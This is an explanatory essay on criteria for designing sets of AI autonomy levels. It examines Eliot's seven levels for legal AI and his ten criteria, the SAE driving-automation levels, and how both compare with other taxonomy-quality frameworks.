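# Criteria for Designing a Set of AI Autonomy Levels

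## Autonomy levels and the ten criteria for judging them

An autonomy level is a category that describes how far a system acts without human involvement. A group of these levels, together with their definitions, is a level set. Level sets exist for cars, surgical robots, virtual assistants and legal software, and most run from a level at which a person does everything to one at which the system needs no human involvement. They serve as shorthand that lets a regulator write a rule for one level and not another, or a buyer ask a vendor which level a product has reached.

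Autonomy levels are a useful shorthand only if the set is well designed. A set can have too many or too few levels, miss systems it should cover, or draw its boundaries so loosely that a vendor can pick whichever level sells best. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, Lance Eliot (2020) set out ten criteria for judging such designs. Each criterion is a standard for the set, such as completeness, not a level within it.

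### The six levels of driving automation

The set that Eliot took as his model comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers that most people cite by its number, J3016, has six levels. They all refer to what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning maneuvers and signaling. Deciding where to go, and when, falls outside it. In plain words, the levels are these:

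- Level 0, No Driving Automation: the driver does all of the driving, even if the car can give a warning or brake for a moment in an emergency.
- Level 1, Driver Assistance: the system handles either the steering or the speed, but not both at once, and the driver does the rest and supervises.
- Level 2, Partial Driving Automation: the system handles steering and speed together while the driver watches the road and supervises.
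- Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation: the system does all of the driving in certain conditions, but a person must stay ready to take over when it asks or when the vehicle plainly malfunctions.
- Level 4, High Driving Automation: the system does all of the driving in certain conditions and, if it cannot continue, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without help.
- Level 5, Full Driving Automation: the system does the same wherever a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive.

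The six levels are based on five questions about the system. Does it handle steering or speed? Does it handle both at once? Does it also detect and respond to objects and events? Does it also perform the fallback, meaning the response when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it can manage? Does it work only in certain conditions? A yes to the first question alone gives Level 1, and each further yes, up to the fourth, adds a level. A system that gets all four is Level 4 if it works only in certain conditions and Level 5 if it has no such limit.

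Those "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they include the places, weather, times of day or types of road in which a system's designers mean it to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport along one prescribed route to a distribution center 30 miles away. Either vehicle could be Level 4 but not Level 5, however well it drove, because its ODD is limited. Levels 1 to 4 all have an ODD, so an accurate description of a system at one of those levels has to give both the level and the ODD.

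The levels describe the role a person is supposed to play, which may differ from what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that keeps the distance to the car ahead) is negligent but is still the driver. A single car can also offer features at different levels, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studies how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE standard, partly because of concerns about its clarity. The September 2026 revision of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, keeps the six levels but rewrites their short labels. "Partial Driving Automation" has become "Driver support for steering AND speed", followed by a reminder that the driver must supervise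 continually. With the old adjectives (partial, conditional, high), readers had to look up what the human still had to do, but the new labels include it. The revision also warns that the labels are not the definitions.

### Automation and autonomy

The 2021 edition deliberately leaves the word "autonomous" out of all six level names. SAE International follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining automation as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labor. This definition fits a system that performs any part of the driving task, however small.

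"Autonomous" is harder to define. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence long used it for systems that have the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Its use later broadened to cover everything a system does, so that it meant roughly the same as "automated". SAE International objects that this broader use obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions such as collecting data, which would make it cooperative rather than autonomous. Some people use the word only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some state laws set the threshold at roughly Level 3. Lawyers also use autonomy to mean the capacity for self-government. Even the most advanced driving system isn't autonomous in that sense, because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

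Eliot keeps both "automation" and "autonomy" and uses them to divide the scale. He quotes Galdon and colleagues, who studied virtual assistants and define automation as performing a limited set of pre-programmed tasks under supervision, and autonomy as carrying out a user's goals without supervision, with the ability to learn and change over time. He uses a simpler definition himself, calling a legal system autonomous if it performs legal reasoning without human help and about as well as a person versed in it. He treats anything short of that as automation that assists a lawyer.

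These definitions can classify the same product differently. Suppose a program drafts wills to a lawyer's standard with no lawyer involved, but never changes after its release. It would be autonomous on Eliot's working definition, at least for wills, but not on the one he quotes, which requires learning. He declines to settle what autonomy is in general, which is probably sensible for a paper about law, but the choice of definition affects which systems reach the upper levels.

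"Autonomy level" is an imprecise name because most level sets include categories with no autonomy. Eliot, who worked from the 2018 edition of the driving standard, introduces its categories as "six levels of autonomy", which conflicts with the 2021 text.

### Eliot's seven levels for legal AI

Eliot, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, was concerned that the law had no established set of autonomy levels. He wrote that this had let vendors and others make misleading and sometimes false claims about what their legal software could do, and he expected the problem to get worse as more AI went into such products. With a shared set of levels, buyers could compare products on equal terms, and law firms would know what they were getting. Lawyers could tell whether a tool was likely to assist or replace them, and researchers could measure progress.

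He proposed seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. He started with a minimum of two and added a level wherever he saw a need.

| Level | Name | Example or description | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
| 1 | Simple Assistance Automation | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced Assistance Automation | Plain-language queries, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some in use |
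| 3 | Semi-Autonomous Automation | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4 | Domain Autonomous | Works alone within a specific legal domain | None yet |
| 5 | Fully Autonomous | Works alone across all legal domains | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman Autonomous | Exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

True autonomy begins at Level 4, which adapts the operational design domain (ODD) from driving by using an area of law, such as bankruptcy or immigration, in place of roads and weather. Level 6 is a placeholder that may never be filled, and Eliot takes no position on whether AI will reach it.

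His examples separate Levels 1, 2 and 3 largely by technique, and machine learning appears at both 2 and 3. This fits poorly with his earlier statement that he will avoid discussing particular AI techniques because they keep changing. In the same discussion, he quotes the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who associates autonomy with functionality rather than specific techniques. The driving standard avoids this problem by separating levels according to which part of the job the system does.

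A designer can arrive at a level set in more than one way, and Eliot names four routes:

- take a generic level set and apply it to the domain as it is;
- take a generic level set and adapt it to the domain;
- start from scratch for the domain;
- borrow a level set from another domain and transform it.

His example of a generic set is a ten-level scale that he credits to Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). It ranges from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. He took the fourth route himself, starting from the driving levels because they are widely accepted. He argues that in theory the route makes no difference as long as the result suits the domain, but in practice the starting point can leave unwelcome artifacts.

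One of his own examples shows how that might happen. In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots, which Eliot presents as a reuse of the driving levels. Several of the names match closely, but their meanings differ. At the "conditional" level, a car does all of the driving until it asks a person to take over, whereas a medical robot generates strategies and waits for a person to choose or approve one. At the "high" level, a car needs no supervision, while a medical robot makes decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. Someone who inferred the medical levels from the car levels would underestimate how much the robots rely on people, which matters to patients.

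SAE International also borrowed its driving levels, largely adopting an earlier set from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. It then added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names accordingly and wrote supporting definitions. Revising an existing set within the same domain is not one of Eliot's four routes, but a designer who already has a workable set may well prefer it.

### The ten criteria

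Whichever route a designer takes, the result needs checking. Eliot lists ten "key characteristics" that a set of levels ought to have:

1. Scope: the set makes clear which tasks and systems it applies to.
2. Sufficiency of reason: every level has an adequate justification for being there.
3. Completeness: the levels together cover the whole scope, without spilling over into matters outside it.
4. Applicability: people can apply the levels to real cases as well as discuss them in the abstract.
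5. Usefulness: applying the levels does somebody some good.
6. Understandability: people can readily grasp the levels and explain them to others.
7. Foolproofness: the set makes it hard to claim a level that a system has not earned.
8. Occam's razor: the set is as simple as it can be, everything else being equal.
9. Differentiable: each level stands clearly apart from every other.
10. Logical progression: the levels follow a meaningful order, usually from less autonomy to more.

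Eliot numbers the criteria only for ease of reference and states that their order implies no priority or ranking, so a designer has no rule for cases where two criteria conflict. For instance, a boundary precise enough to stop false claims may be too intricate for most lawyers to follow. The wording of the eighth criterion suggests some precedence, however. Occam's razor applies only when everything else is equal, so a simpler set is preferable only if it is no worse on the other nine criteria.

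The set of ten criteria is easily confused with the set of levels it is used to judge, which has seven members in Eliot's case and six in the driving standard. It is fair to ask that both sets be parsimonious, meaning no larger than their purpose requires, but the eighth criterion covers only the levels. Eliot gives the example of a designer who has twenty levels and should prefer ten if the shorter set loses nothing. He writes only that the criteria form a "bounded set", a choice that needs its own defense.

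A redundant autonomy level causes different problems from a redundant criterion. If two levels mean nearly the same thing, vendors of similar products will end up with different level numbers, and merging the levels will change the ratings of products already on the market. Applicability and usefulness could plausibly be the same criterion, since Eliot himself describes usefulness as an addition to applicability. If they are, merging them would shorten the checklist for evaluating a level set without changing any product's rating.

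Eliot argues that his seven levels meet the ten criteria, but he reports no data. After describing the levels, he repeats the criteria and says he hopes his discussion has adequately shown that the levels conform. A test might have asked several lawyers to sort the same legal products into levels independently and measured how often they agreed, or checked whether they could tell from a level's name what a product at that level does. Eliot calls the framework a draft and asks for further research, including a more detailed specification of each level and a more rigorous way to measure whether a system qualifies for its level. He supports the criteria themselves with reasons and illustrations, but offers no evidence that a set of levels that meets all ten serves lawyers better than one that meets six.

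## Why a short list of criteria, and whether these ten are the right ones

Eliot does offer an argument for working from a list of criteria. It takes up only a few sentences of his paper, and it is easier to test in numbered steps:

1. The quality of a level set depends on several factors.
2. A designer who leaves out a notable factor, by accident or on purpose, may weaken the set or make it useless.
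3. A designer should therefore work systematically through a definite list of factors.

These steps don't explain why the list should be short. If the danger lies in leaving something out, the longest list would be the safest. To justify limiting the list's length, Eliot's argument also needs the unstated premise that a list too long to apply offers no protection.

### Testing the premises

The quality of a set of levels depends on several factors. For example, a set could have just two levels, one for legal software that needs a lawyer and one for software that doesn't. It would be simple and cover every product, but a law firm choosing between ten research tools would find all ten at the same level. Simplicity and the other factors may all just be ways to make a set useful, but a designer who hears only that a set isn't useful doesn't know what to change.

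The claim about omissions is harder to judge because a designer can leave a factor off a checklist and still handle it well in the levels. For example, the guiding principles that SAE International published with its driving levels don't mention completeness, yet the levels run from no driving automation to full driving automation.

Which factors count as notable also depends on the mistakes that designers tend to make, so a list that is complete for one kind of designer can be incomplete for another. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025) point out that existing criteria for taxonomies overlook logical adequacy, which requires each subcategory to be a kind of the category above it. A taxonomy that files bread under beverages fails this test. They suspect that earlier researchers left the criterion out because people rarely make such errors,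 but software that builds taxonomies automatically may make them more often. A designer of autonomy levels can probably ignore it, since most level sets have no subcategories.

Some indirect evidence supports the unstated premise about length. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how ExxonMobil reviews AI agents and warn that people may apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. Their warning is about frameworks of levels, which legal and risk staff must use alongside engineers, but it could plausibly apply to a list of criteria too.

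Long lists of criteria exist. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, started from an earlier review that had found 43 quality attributes in 54 publications on information systems. They found no definition for 17 of these attributes in the original publications. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, counted 41 criteria in articles that evaluated a taxonomy, and two-thirds of those criteria appeared in three articles or fewer. Researchers seem to use only a few criteria from such lists. None of this shows what the maximum length should be, or that ten criteria are better than seven or fourteen.

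### Five other lists

Even if the list should be short, these ten criteria may not be the right ones. One way to check is to compare them with lists that other people made for similar purposes.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, wrote for researchers who classify things such as mobile applications. They define a taxonomy as a set of *n* dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. A level set is the simplest case, with *n* = 1 and the levels as the characteristics. A useful taxonomy, they propose, has five attributes:

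- Concise: it has few enough dimensions and characteristics for people to understand and apply.
- Robust: it has enough of them to tell the objects of interest apart.
- Comprehensive: it can classify every known object in the domain or, in a second sense, it includes every dimension that matters.
- Extendible: it has room for new dimensions and characteristics when new kinds of object appear.
- Explanatory: it helps people understand the objects without describing every detail of them.

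Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen wanted measurable attributes. They grouped the definitions they found by meaning, so "completeness", "exhaustiveness" and "generalizability" became one attribute. They then checked their list against 270 software engineering papers and found no new attributes. Five of their seven attributes closely match the five above. The other two are mutual exclusiveness (no object fits two categories in the same dimension) and reliability (independent people classify the same object the same way).

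Each attribute comes with at least one suggested measure, but a measure can fail to detect the flaw it is meant to detect. Wullschleger and colleagues took five existing taxonomies and moved some of their concepts to random places. When they moved only whole branches, one of the suggested measures of robustness did not change, because it depends only on the lowest categories.

SAE International's six guiding principles are about the driving standard as a document. It should be descriptive and informative rather than normative, give functional definitions, and be clear and cogent. It should also be consistent with current industry practice, consistent with prior art where practicable, and useful across disciplines, including engineering, law and the media. Eliot quotes all six but doesn't explain how his ten criteria relate to them.

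Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, derived six principles from nine existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They recommend a focus on:

- capabilities, not processes;
- generality and performance;
- cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones;
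- potential, not deployment;
- ecological validity, meaning tests that resemble real tasks people value;
- the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

Most of these are about what to measure, and only the last is a reason to have levels at all. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 levels, is also mainly about what to measure. It proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

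Zheng and colleagues have the shortest list, with three principles. Rigor means different reviewers reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. Stability means the levels still apply as the technology changes. Usability means the levels are few, have clear meanings, and progress intuitively.

The table below matches these lists with Eliot's ten criteria. Its last four rows are criteria missing from Eliot's list. A dash means there is no counterpart, and some of the matches are debatable because the lists use different words for different purposes.

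| Criterion | Nickerson and colleagues | Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen | SAE International | Morris and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | – | – | – | Cognitive, not physical, tasks | – |
| Sufficiency of reason | – | Conciseness (partly) | – | – | – |
| Completeness | Comprehensive | Comprehensiveness | – | – | – |
| Applicability | – | Placeholder only | – | Ecological validity (partly) | Usability |
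| Usefulness | Goal of all five | Placeholder only | Useful across disciplines | – | Usability (partly) |
| Understandability | Concise (partly) | Reliability | Clear and cogent | – | Usability |
| Foolproofness | – | – | – | – | Rigor (partly) |
| Occam's razor | Concise | Conciseness | – | – | Usability |
| Differentiable | Robust | Robustness, mutual exclusiveness | Clear and cogent (partly) | – | Rigor |
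| Logical progression | – | – | – | Path, not endpoint | Usability |
| *Agreement between raters* | – | Reliability | – | – | Rigor |
| *Room for extension* | Extendible | Extensibility | – | – | – |
| *Stability* | – | – | Functional definitions (partly) | Capabilities, not processes (partly) | Stability |
| *Explanatory power* | Explanatory | Explanatory | Informative (partly) | – | – |

Agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists aren't fully independent. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen drew on papers that had used the five attributes from 2013, and Morris et al. and Zheng et al. both cite the driving levels.

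Neither general list of taxonomy attributes in the table includes logical progression, since most taxonomies have no order. Biological classification, for example, doesn't rank mammals above reptiles. Foolproofness is almost unique to Eliot's list. Researchers who sort mobile applications seldom need to worry that developers will misrepresent an application's category, whereas a vendor of legal software has a financial interest in the level its product receives. These two criteria are the most specific to autonomy levels, and a designer who borrowed a general list would miss both.

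### Which of the ten overlap

The clearest overlap is between applicability and usefulness. People can't benefit from levels they can't apply, so a set that is useful in Eliot's sense must also be applicable. Logically, then, applicability adds nothing to a list that already includes usefulness. But a set can be applicable without being useful. A law firm could sort every product it owns by the size of the installation file and learn nothing about what any of them does.

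Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen go further and drop both applicability and usefulness. They found that researchers treat the two words as synonyms and usually test for either one by sorting some sample data. They call both words "placeholders" for measurable attributes, such as conciseness and reliability. Dropping applicability seems right, but dropping usefulness seems risky, because a level set could do well on all seven of their attributes and still not help anyone make a decision.

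Kundisch and colleagues ask, in order, whether a design is a taxonomy, whether it is applicable, and whether it is useful. Designers can answer the first two questions themselves while building the taxonomy, but they need feedback from users of the finished taxonomy to answer the third. Sorting sample data shows that people can apply the categories, but not that the categories are useful.

Eliot's criteria of differentiability, sufficiency of reason and Occam's razor also overlap. He connects the first and last himself, writing that the designer could merge two levels that nobody can tell apart, in keeping with the razor. A level that duplicates another also has no adequate reason to exist, so duplication breaks all three criteria.

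In other cases, though, a level can meet one of these two criteria without meeting the other. Suppose a designer divided Eliot's Level 1 into software sold by subscription and software sold outright. Anyone could tell the two new levels apart, but there would be no reason to include both in a scale of autonomy. Eliot's Level 3, the semi-autonomous level, has the opposite problem. He includes it because some systems fall in a gray area between ordinary automation and autonomy, but he admits that he has no precise boundary between it and Level 2. Differentiability should therefore be a separate criterion.

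Sufficiency of reason has a weaker claim to a place on the list. If a level has no justification, the designer can remove it and get a simpler set that is no worse, so any set that satisfies the razor also satisfies this criterion. The criterion is still useful in practice because it requires a designer to write down a reason for each level, as Eliot does when he builds up from two levels to seven, and readers can then dispute the reasons. A designer who merges the two criteria should keep that requirement as part of the razor.

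### What the ten leave out

The most serious omission from the ten criteria is agreement between raters. Differentiability covers whether the levels are defined distinctly, but two careful people can read the same clear definitions and still put a product at different levels. Zheng and colleagues want consistent conclusions because a company may use the assessments to approve a system or decide who is accountable for it. Eliot acknowledges that people will argue over the boundary between his Levels 1 and 2, and he relies on what he calls a reasonableness test, in which people judge by the overall spirit of the levels. Knowing whether reasonable people reach the same answer would require comparing their ratings.

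Understandability seems to require more than this kind of agreement. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen treat the two as the same, following a definition in which decision rules are understandable if independent people apply them consistently. But two specialists could agree on the level of every product while their clients had no idea what the levels meant, and Eliot wants levels that people can readily explain to others.

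Room for extension matters because new kinds of system will appear. Eliot leaves Level 6 empty at the top of his scale, and he expects that designers will have to adjust any set of levels as people's idea of ordinary automation shifts. He doesn't make room for extension a criterion, though, and his numbering makes it hard to add a level anywhere but at the top. A new level between 2 and 3 would push every higher level up by one, so an unchanged product rated Level 4 would become Level 5. Calling the new level 2.5 would be confusing, since Eliot rules out fractional ratings.

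Stability conflicts with extension, because each addition changes something people have already learned. Zheng and colleagues argue that levels tied to particular model capabilities, benchmarks or designs risk becoming obsolete, and they recommend defining levels by a system's observable behavior and its authority to make decisions. SAE International's preference for functional definitions supports this approach, as does Morris and colleagues' advice to focus on capabilities rather than processes. Eliot's Levels 1 to 3, which he separates largely by technique, would do badly on stability. A set can be stable while its text improves. The 2018, 2021 and 2026 editions of the driving standard all have six levels, although the wording around them changed.

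Nickerson and colleagues say that if a taxonomy has explanatory power, a person should be able to place an object in it from the object's characteristics, and to infer those characteristics from its place without seeing the full details. The driving levels do this fairly well. A reader who learns only that a car feature is Level 3 can infer that a person must be ready to take over.

Nickerson and colleagues discuss a proposal by Parsons and Wand that a useful classification must support inferences of this kind, but they reject it as a universal requirement. Even if not every taxonomy needs this property, autonomy levels do, because people use them as shorthand for facts they haven't checked.

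The word "descriptive" can cause confusion because it is used in two senses. SAE International wants its standard to be descriptive rather than normative, meaning that it imposes no requirements on manufacturers. Nickerson and colleagues cite Bailey, author of a 1994 book on classification in the social sciences, for the view that a typology is weak if it is descriptive rather than explanatory. A level set can meet both SAE's aim and Bailey's by imposing no rules while still telling readers something they can use.

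None of the lists in the table covers who controls the levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes five criteria for judging definitions of AGI and adds an audit of who wrote each definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. He chose and scored the definitions alone and says the framework still needs independent testing. The same concern applies to autonomy levels. A vendor could write a set that is clear, complete and well ordered but puts the boundaries where its own products look best. Eliot touches on this when he suggests that a standards body might one day specify the levels and certify products,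 but none of his ten criteria requires one.

### How short the list could be

The razor can also shorten Eliot's own list. Merging applicability into usefulness, and sufficiency of reason into the razor, would leave eight criteria, with little loss as long as designers still wrote down a reason for each level. Agreement between raters could serve as the test of differentiability, and explanatory power could count as part of a shorthand's usefulness. Stability and room for extension don't fit under any existing criterion, so adding them would bring the total back to ten.

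A much shorter list would miss serious flaws. If someone shuffled the numbers on the six driving levels, so that full automation became Level 2 and driver assistance became Level 5, every feature would still belong to exactly one level, and trained raters would still agree on which. The shuffled set would pass most of the tests that Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen propose, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that a higher number meant more automation. Their list would also fail to catch a set that is easy to abuse, because reliability measures agreement among people who are trying to classify a system correctly, while a vendor who wants a higher rating is not trying to do so.

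The three principles from Zheng and colleagues are easy to remember, but they combine several requirements. A set could fail on usability because it has too many levels, because their meanings are unclear or because their order makes no sense, and each problem needs a different fix. The principles also omit completeness, so a reviewer could approve a set that has no level for some of the systems it is supposed to cover. Someone designing a framework needs the longer list, though the short one may suit people who explain the framework to colleagues.

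### Necessary but not sufficient

A level set might meet every criterion on the best possible list and still be of no use. Nickerson and colleagues describe their five attributes as necessary conditions for a useful taxonomy, but they don't claim that the five are sufficient.

The only sufficient condition they can offer is that a taxonomy is useful if others use it. They admit that this is a tautology, and that designers can judge a taxonomy this way only by releasing it and seeing whether people use it. They would prefer a condition that designers could check beforehand, but they expect it to depend on the taxonomy's purpose. For a taxonomy meant to help people find their way around a field, the test might be how easily they find related things grouped together. For one meant to help people make discoveries, the test might be whether it leads them to notice something new.

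People may use a scale of autonomy levels because a regulation requires it or because vendors like how it makes their products look, so its use doesn't show that it helps buyers.

It is also unclear whether the attributes are strictly necessary. Nickerson and colleagues count the Linnaean taxonomy of biology among the useful ones, yet it has far more categories than anyone could keep in mind, which is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement of conciseness. They leave the maximum number of categories, and the minimum needed for robustness, to future research. Until those numbers are known, it is safer to treat the attributes as matters of degree and a serious failure on any one as a warning.

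Eliot seems to accept the main point. He writes that a framework that meets his ten characteristics isn't necessarily settled, and that open questions remain about his own framework. A designer can therefore use his criteria to reject or repair a set of levels, but not to confirm that lawyers will be better off with it.

### How researchers make taxonomies in practice

Designers often work without any list. Nickerson and colleagues searched leading journals and conferences for papers published up to 2009 with "taxonomy" or "typology" in the title, and found 73 that proposed a new one. They sorted the papers by method:

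| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Inductive: derive the categories from observed cases | 27 |
| Deductive: derive the categories from theory | 19 |
| Intuitive: propose whatever categories make sense to the author | 24 |
| Other | 3 |

About a third of the papers took an intuitive approach. The share was highest in computer science, at 10 of 20 papers, and lowest in business research, at 1 of 12. These figures are approximate because 30 of the 73 papers didn't state their method. Nickerson and colleagues inferred the method where they could and otherwise counted the paper as intuitive, which they acknowledge may sometimes be wrong.

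The software engineering papers that Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen examined suggest a similar lack of system. Only 56 of the 270 showed any sign that a quality attribute had been considered. Most of those 56 covered applicability, and just 10 covered reliability. The other taxonomies may still be good, but readers have little evidence for judging them.

In response to the habits they found, Nickerson and colleagues proposed a step-by-step procedure that uses their five attributes to help decide when to stop building a taxonomy. Kundisch and colleagues, one of whom had helped create the procedure, later checked whether practice had improved. Of the 164 articles they analyzed, 160 built a taxonomy, and 77% of those used the procedure. That figure probably overstates how widely the procedure had spread, because many of the articles came from a search for papers that cite it. Of the 15 taxonomy-building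 papers they found by searching journals for keywords, only 4 used it.

Authors who used the procedure didn't always apply it carefully or explain what they had done. Only 22% of the 160 articles reported the building process transparently, giving details such as the number of objects examined and the conditions for stopping. Fewer than half made clear whether their categories were mutually exclusive. About a third of the 164 articles evaluated the taxonomy, most often by showing how it applied to real objects. Authors who checked for the five attributes often did so by agreeing among themselves that the taxonomy had them.

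These results count against Eliot's argument, because many researchers didn't systematically apply a list that was short and well known. Kundisch and colleagues concluded that designers needed more guidance and published an 18-step process with 26 recommendations. They interviewed experienced taxonomy authors about whether the guidance was understandable and likely to be useful, but did not test whether designers would follow it. They recommend repeating the survey after a few years, which would also help show whether people ignore longer lists.

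## Scope and completeness: what the levels apply to and what they must cover

A designer has to define the scope of a set of levels before checking its completeness, because a complete set is one that covers everything in its scope. Defining the scope means deciding which tasks count and what kind of thing receives a level.

It is easy to overlook what receives the level, since "Level 3" sounds the same whatever it describes. Suppose a company sells a program that drafts leases and checks them against rent law. Someone who says "Level 3" could be talking about any of these:

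| What receives the level | Example |
|---|---|
| A task | Checking a lease against rent law |
| A feature | The program's lease-checking function |
| A product | The whole program, including its drafting function |
| A deployment | The program as one law firm uses it, with a lawyer approving every lease |
| A field | The most that any software can do with leases |

Autonomy levels can differ between tasks and between programs. One program might check leases alone but need a lawyer's help to draft them, while another does both alone.

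### Which tasks count as legal reasoning

Eliot sets the scope of his levels as all forms of legal reasoning, and he admits that this is easier to state than to spell out. One proposal is that legal reasoning is whatever lawyers do. But lawyers also calculate the hours they will bill to a client, which doesn't look like legal reasoning. He therefore narrows the proposal to what lawyers do when they practice law, and borrows a model definition from the American Bar Association (ABA). It covers work that applies legal principles and judgment to a person's situation and requires the knowledge and skill of someone trained in the law. The ABA lists four kinds:

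- advising people on their legal rights or responsibilities;
- selecting, drafting or completing legal documents that affect someone's rights;
- representing someone before a court or similar body, which includes preparing documents and gathering evidence;
- negotiating legal rights or responsibilities on someone's behalf.

Adding up billable hours falls outside this definition if the task is only arithmetic. Deciding whether a client has to pay for a lawyer's travel time may require interpreting the fee agreement, which looks much more like legal reasoning. A level set would have to treat these as separate tasks, even if a lawyer does them together.

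Jurors are a harder case because they have no legal training, so their work doesn't fit the ABA's definition, and some people argue that they use only common sense. Eliot thinks they still use some form of legal reasoning, and he includes them, along with judges. He stipulates that any amount of legal reasoning puts a task in scope, to avoid deciding how much it must contain.

This rule means Eliot doesn't have to choose a threshold, but it makes the scope very wide. A payroll program that works out overtime pay applies a little employment law, so it seems to need a level. Because it does this without a lawyer, it might even qualify for Level 4 in a very narrow legal domain, although Eliot wrote in 2020 that no Level 4 systems existed. The wide scope also makes Level 5, the top level, harder to reach, because a system that could replace any lawyer or judge would still fall short if it couldn't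 do the legal part of a juror's work.

SAE International sets a sharper boundary for its driving levels, which cover only systems that perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control are out of scope because they act only for a moment, and hazard warnings are excluded because they don't drive the car. None of these changes the driver's role, which is what the levels describe. A buyer therefore can't tell from a level whether a car will brake by itself in an emergency, but the standard states the exclusion and the reason for it on its first substantive page.

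### What receives the level

In Eliot's scheme, each task has its own level. A law office that does some tasks entirely on paper and uses advanced software for others can be at Level 0 for the former and Level 2 or higher for the latter. He expects some people to misread the levels by rating the whole office Level 0 because part of its work is manual, and others by rating it Level 1 because part is automated.

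But he thinks it would be wrong to call a task Level 0 if the office does it by hand even though software for it exists. He would rather people used the levels to describe "the state of the whole" than to assess one particular practice. On this view, a task's level depends on what software is available to the profession, not on what one office uses.

That seems to conflict with one of his main reasons for proposing the levels, which was to rate vendors' products so that buyers could compare them. One lease-drafting program might fill in a template, while another writes new clauses to suit the tenant. If the level describes lease drafting as a whole, there is only one level, presumably set by the better program, and it wouldn't help a firm choose between the two.

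The preference also conflicts with his own table, which gives manual work on paper as the example of Level 0 and lists that level as in use. Word processors can help with almost any written legal work, so if available software counted, very few tasks would still be at Level 0.

Eliot could keep both uses by rating products first. If ℓ(*p*, *t*) is the level at which product *p* performs task *t*, then the state of the field for that task is the highest level that any product reaches:

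*F*(*t*) = max over all *p* of ℓ(*p*, *t*)

Buyers would look at a product's rating, ℓ(*p*, *t*), and researchers measuring progress would follow the maximum rating, *F*(*t*), over time. The ratings have to start with individual products rather than the state of the field, because nobody can work out each product's rating from the maximum.

SAE International assigns levels to features, not vehicles. It gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. When all of them are off, driving is at Level 0. Rating this car by its highest-level feature could be dangerous, because someone who bought a "Level 4 car" might stop watching the road on the highway, where only the Level 2 feature is working. A single level for the whole vehicle makes sense mainly for vehicles that run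 without a driver on every trip, because the vehicle and the feature are then effectively the same.

The driving levels also describe how a feature is designed, not how it is deployed. A feature that its manufacturer designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 on a test car, even though a test driver supervises it and takes over when necessary. Similarly, a will-drafting program designed to work alone would keep its level even if a law firm had a lawyer check every will. A buyer could use the level to judge what the program can do, but a client couldn't learn from it whether a lawyer had read the will.

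No single unit will suit everyone. Kundisch and colleagues advise designers to specify the phenomenon, the users and the purpose before they build a taxonomy. They add that there is no single right angle on a phenomenon, so designers should state which one they have chosen. A level set for legal software could do this in one sentence, such as "these levels apply to individual features of legal products, as designed". Eliot's paper has no such sentence, and readers have to infer the unit from examples that suggest different ones.

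### Stating completeness formally

Once the tasks and the unit are fixed, the scope becomes a set of objects, *O*. It might contain every driving feature, for instance, or every legal product. Let *L* be the set of levels and, for each level ℓ, let *E*(ℓ) be everything that meets the definition of that level, whether or not it is in scope. Three conditions are then easy to separate:

- **Completeness:** for every object *o* in *O*, there is at least one level ℓ in *L* such that *o* is in *E*(ℓ).
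- **The converse:** for every level ℓ in *L*, there is at least one object *o* in *O* such that *o* is in *E*(ℓ).
- **No overshoot:** for every level ℓ in *L*, everything in *E*(ℓ) is also in *O*.

Completeness requires that every object have at least one level. The rule that no object has more than one is part of differentiability. Because completeness is a condition on objects, a set of levels can meet it and still ignore facets that matter.

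Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a designer can add a level for "everything else" or have one level that covers all systems. Yet Kundisch and colleagues found that only 37% of the taxonomy-building articles they examined made clear whether the categories covered everything. They recommend that designers either ensure full coverage or justify each exception.

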